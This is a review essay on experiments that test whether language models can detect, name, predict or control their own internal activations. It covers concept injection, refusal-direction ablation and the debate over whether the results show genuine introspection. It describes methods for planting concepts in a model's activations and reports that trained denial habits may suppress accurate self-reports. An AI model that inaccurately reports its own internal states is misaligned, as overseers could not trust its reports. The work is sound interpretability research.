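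### Adding a concept to a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted known concepts in Anthropic's Claude models, a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer (one stage of the model's processing) after the request "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words left the part specific to bread:

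$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{bread}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{other words}}$$

Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ during an unrelated conversation, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}$$

In that conversation, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so nobody could tell from it which trials had one.

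A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word. Otherwise, it could have inferred the concept from its own repeated mentions of bread, as any reader could.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, they never reported an injected thought. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check whether injection makes the model answer yes to any question. The model did not answer yes more often. Anthropic announced these results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

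The model still failed in most trials. It missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its output. After an injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. In another trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting any thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. It also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. An agent doing a task gets no such explanation, so success in the main experiment is weak evidence that models monitor themselves unprompted.

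Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary behaviour. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to write that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point. The text was identical in both cases, so the answer depended on the model's earlier activations. The model may check what it had been about to write, or the injection may have made the earlier conversation seem to be about bread, so that the word no longer looked out of place.

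### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model that detects an injection can also identify what was injected. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the layers they tested.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
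|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out garbled and off-topic responses, which were common with strong injections. The false-alarm tests were also small. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 50 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. The best detection rates are still far higher than false alarms could explain.

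If a model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, though at only 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was.

Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, which helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a response, and right ones came 15 to 43 words in. This suggests the injection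 gradually steers the model towards the right word as it writes. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

The controls make the detection rates less impressive. In 29% of coherent responses at one setting, Qwen under injection also claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but some of those reports probably came from a general tendency to accept strange suggestions.

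In another control, the prompt asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. At many layers, the models answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves, although they had no information about the other model. At some layers, they answered yes much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that argument, because the prompt about the other model was longer, and equally long prompts about the model itself also lowered detection. With a short prompt, the models still often reported injections in themselves more than in the other model, but the result depended heavily on the wording.

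Naming a concept doesn't require introspection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that has been stimulated so that it tends to write "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. In *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, Laserson describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it had to name an injected word. With nothing injected, Claude named "elephant", the most prominent concept in a small set of its internal representations at the time. When the researchers replaced that concept with "lightning", Claude named "lightning". Claude could therefore put the contents of an internal state into words, but it named an injected thought when there was none.

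Detecting an internal state may still be useful even if the model can't identify its content. The feeling of knowing that Nelson and Narens describe is just as vague, yet people use it to control how they search their memory. If an agent had a similar signal that its processing had gone wrong, it could stop and check.

### What happens inside the model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced detection through the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They analysed the model's activity in terms of features, which are recurring patterns that each tend to appear in response to something recognisable.

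Some features, called gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected concept activates many other features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer that it detects a thought. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but they all act on much the same gates.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates. When they injected a concept but set the gates back to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but suppressed the gates as an injection would, the model reported a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates affected naming much less. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a positive answer, the model named the right concept in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. Naming and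 detection therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour.

The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested copies of another model, OLMo, saved at successive stages. Training on examples of good responses did not produce reliable detection, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses did.

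Training can also hide the ability. Chatbots often learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this suppressed true reports. When they removed the pattern of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect what a model has learned to report as much as what it can detect.

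These results rule out the simplest explanation, that some concepts happen to resemble the pattern for "yes". For example, among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, it often detected both the difference between the two and the exact opposite of that difference, which could not both resemble a single "yes" pattern. But the gates also respond to text in which someone gives a negative answer, so they may be part of a general mechanism for saying no. Switching off a default answer when the activations are unusual is a kind of monitoring, but it doesn't require the model to represent that they are unusual.

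### Predicting measurements of its own activations

Injection puts a model in a state that would hardly ever occur naturally. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, instead tested models on activations that ordinary sentences produce. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it.

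The sentences described moral or immoral behaviour. For each one, the researchers averaged the model's activations at one layer into a single list of numbers $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, measured how far it pointed in a chosen direction $\mathbf{w}$, and turned the result into a label:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} > \text{threshold}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

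The model saw a series of labeled sentences and then had to predict the label of a new one. Nobody told it what the labels meant. One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were those along which the activations varied most, and most had no obvious meaning.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and it did better on directions that explained more of the variation. But it did much worse than an ideal observer of its activations would have. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

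Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels closer to a judgment about one's own knowledge. They prompted Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 with questions and a false answer to each, for example that George Auriol, who worked in Paris, had worked in London. While the model reasoned, they measured how strongly each answer (here, Paris and London) was present in its activations.

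To do this, they copied the activations from one position and layer into a separate run of the model, which had to describe them in words. If the description mentioned Paris, that position and layer scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The average is the "belief dominance" of an answer $b$:

$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi_{i,\ell}(b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions in the model's reasoning, $L$ is the number of layers and $\psi$ is the score of 0 or 1. If Paris appeared at 30 of 100 combinations of position and layer, its belief dominance would be 0.3.

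The researchers sorted these values into low, medium and high. Each model saw 30 questions with their labels and had to predict the labels of other questions without answering them. Guessing would give 33% correct. On factual questions, Gemma got 42% to 48% right and Llama 46% to 54%. On a harder set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma got 39% to 43% right, but Llama was barely above chance.

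### Can the text explain the predictions?

A model can predict a label computed from its activations without reading them if the label also follows from the text, as when moral sentences mostly have one label and immoral sentences the other. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with as little computation.

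*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes one case that fails this standard. A model seemed able to report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But it generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. Another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

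Singh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the prediction experiments. They trained simple classifiers on the input alone, using the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it. On the directions of greatest variation, the classifiers matched or beat Llama's predictions when given the same number of examples. For the moral direction, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before computing it, so the resulting direction had nothing to do with morality. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the score it would get by always choosing the more common label.

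For Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' labels, the classifiers received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome", without the question or the false claim. The ranges below cover both pairs of names.

| Model and answer | Model's own predictions | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 55% to 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 48% to 50% |
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 49% to 50% |
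| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% to 57% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up simple properties such as how common a name is. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models saw only 30. This leaves open whether the models used the information in the names, but the original conclusion still doesn't follow, because that information was available to them.

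The result with shuffled labels is also open to doubt. Those labels define an arbitrary direction in the activations, and a system could have access to some of its states but not to every arbitrary combination of them. People can report hunger but not the activity of a random set of neurons. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that Llama did worse on directions that explain little of the variation. The critique therefore shows that these experiments don't establish privileged access, and Singh and colleagues accept that a different version might.

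The best evidence on the other side comes from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' own intervention. They kept the question the same and injected a pattern for the false answer into the model's activations. If Gemma had relied only on the text, its predictions should not have changed. But the share of questions for which it predicted a high label for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and the share with a low label fell from 54% to 20%. For the true answer, it predicted "high" less often and "low" more often. Llama's predictions also shifted on factual questions, but not on the pronoun questions.

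Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its prediction from its representations of the two names. Injecting "London" changes one of these representations, so the prediction changes, just as it would if the prompt had mentioned London more often. On this account, the model never uses the strength of its belief. The intervention does prove that the predictions depend on something internal, which the classifiers could neither show nor rule out. To test whether they depend on the strength of a belief, an experimenter would have to change that strength without changing how the model represents the names, and see whether the predictions change too.

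### Injected thoughts and unusual prompts

Concept injection avoids the problem of clues in the text, because the text doesn't change. Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the model detects. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also made the activations unusual, so a model that detects any unusual activations would score the same as one that detects tampering specifically.

They therefore added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with a line such as "You are obsessed with X", and the activations were left unchanged. When the only answer choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But both models also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had pushed them towards the concept.

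That mistake is partly excusable, since someone had put a thought into the model's context, though not by injection. So the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Gemma, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

This weakens the claim that models recognise interference with their activations, but claim 4 doesn't require them to. A person can notice being distracted by a tune without knowing whether it is playing next door or only in their head. Similarly, a model that reacts to both strange prompts and injections is still responding to its own state when it reacts to an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because only Anthropic has access to Opus 4.1's activations, and they write that models could probably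 be trained to tell the two conditions apart.

Their deeper objection concerns second-order representation. Suppose that an injection makes a model's activations unusually large, and that large activations make it likely to write "my activations were altered". The report would be accurate and would have an internal cause, but the model might have nothing more than a tripwire. Singh and colleagues suggest signs that would point to real monitoring:

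- The signal responds to many relevant kinds of abnormality.
- The model uses it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer or changing course.
- It follows the abnormality itself and not merely something that usually accompanies it, such as large activations.

Macar and colleagues' evidence carriers provide some support for the first, since they respond to many different concepts. The second matters most for searching, because monitoring a search without controlling it would not change the search.

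### Can a model change its own activations?

Other experiments have tested control, meaning whether a model can alter its activations on purpose. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while *not* thinking about it. The word was present in the activations above its usual level under both instructions, but more strongly under the first. This held for every model tested. However, the prompt named the word that the model was told to think about or avoid.

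Ji-An and colleagues showed models labeled examples and had them match a label whose meaning they had to infer. In the simplest version, the model wrote a new sentence, and its activations shifted in the direction that matched the label. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model can do this by noticing that the examples with one label are all kind and then writing a kind sentence itself. Ji-An and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which they replaced the model's sentence with a fixed one. Even then, the activations might reflect a kind sentence that the model had been about to write.

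Aoki and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the text gives nothing away. The model had to output the same sentence 50 times and received a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt. The instructions told it to maximise the score but not how the score worked. In fact, a classifier computed it from the activations, for example according to how positive they were about a film. There were three conditions:

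| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward one direction | $s$, for instance how positive the activations are |
| Reward the opposite direction | $100 - s$ |
| Control | A random number from 0 to 100 |

If a model can control its activations, they should become more positive in the first condition and more negative in the second. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, they became more positive in all three conditions. This drift would have looked like learning if the test had not included opposite and random scores.

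The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models on sentiment, morality and truth, at five layers each. They measured the activations and the models' reports about the sentence, which gave 120 comparisons between the two opposite rewards. After correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, far more than chance would explain. But 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment test, 19 came from a single model, Qwen3-8B, and all the effects were small, with those on the activations less than half a standard deviation.

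Even those effects may not show control. A score of 70 is more positive than a score of 30, and reading a series of high scores might by itself make a model's activations more positive. If a sentence starts out mildly positive, the first condition returns high scores and the opposite condition returns low ones, so the activations in the two conditions could diverge without the model controlling them. This could also explain why sentiment gave the most positive results.

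Failing this test doesn't prove that models lack control of their internal states. Repeating a fixed sentence may leave the activations little room to vary, although people in neurofeedback experiments also look at a fixed image and still learn. The models were small compared with today's leading ones, and Aoki and colleagues ran the Qwen models with their reasoning mode off. Still, Lindsey's result suggests that models can activate a concept internally when a prompt names it, while there is little sign that they can discover from feedback alone which internal state to change.

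### Why this bears on consciousness

Higher-order theories tie consciousness to self-monitoring. They hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a further state that represents it. On this view, seeing red becomes a conscious experience when one is in some way aware of seeing red. If they are right, a second-order representation in a language model would bear on whether the model is conscious, as well as on its performance. Lederman and Mahowald mention this implication but take no position on whether the kind of detection they found would be enough for consciousness.

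Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with information becoming available throughout a system. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that a conscious machine would need such a workspace and would also need to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. They were commenting on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper that describes a small set of internal representations that Claude can report and reason with. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude experiences anything.

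Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues designed their experiments around HOT-3, one of the possible indicators of consciousness that Butlin and colleagues listed in 2023. HOT-3 comes from higher-order theories of consciousness. A system meets HOT-3 if it forms beliefs and chooses actions by a general process and is strongly disposed to revise those beliefs based on the results of its metacognitive monitoring.

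They have good evidence for the part about beliefs and actions, if a representation that guides an answer counts as a "belief". They subtracted the false answer's dominance from the true answer's. For Gemma, the typical difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question, and −0.35 when it also asserted the false answer. For Llama, it fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Strengthening the answer a model had not chosen shifted the odds towards it in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

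The evidence for monitoring is the prediction experiment, which has the weaknesses that Singh and colleagues identified. HOT-3 also requires the monitoring to change the beliefs, which the experiments don't test. The models predicted labels in a separate task, and nothing shows that they used the same information while answering a question. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how monitoring might update beliefs, and they stress that meeting an indicator would not prove consciousness.

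Improvement from written search records is even weaker evidence. Suppose an agent reads in its notes that it often gets dates wrong and starts to look them up. It is relying on text that anyone could have written, even though changing its behavior based on information about itself resembles HOT-3. Lindsey excludes such cases by requiring that the link between a state and the model's report of it run inside the model, not through anything the model has written. HOT-3 also concerns a system that monitors its beliefs as it forms them, and a record describes a search that has already finished.

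None of the experiments on internal states gave the model a chance to search. An experiment that did could link this work to Ackerman's delegate game, in which a model chooses between answering and getting help. The experimenter would keep the question and the stored records the same, change the model's activations so that it was less able to recall the answer, and see whether it then searched. Carruthers and Williams object that a missing answer can trigger a search by itself, so the experimenter would also have to change the model's uncertainty signal while leaving the answer intact. If the model then searched even though it could still have answered correctly, its choice would depend at least partly on a signal about its knowledge.
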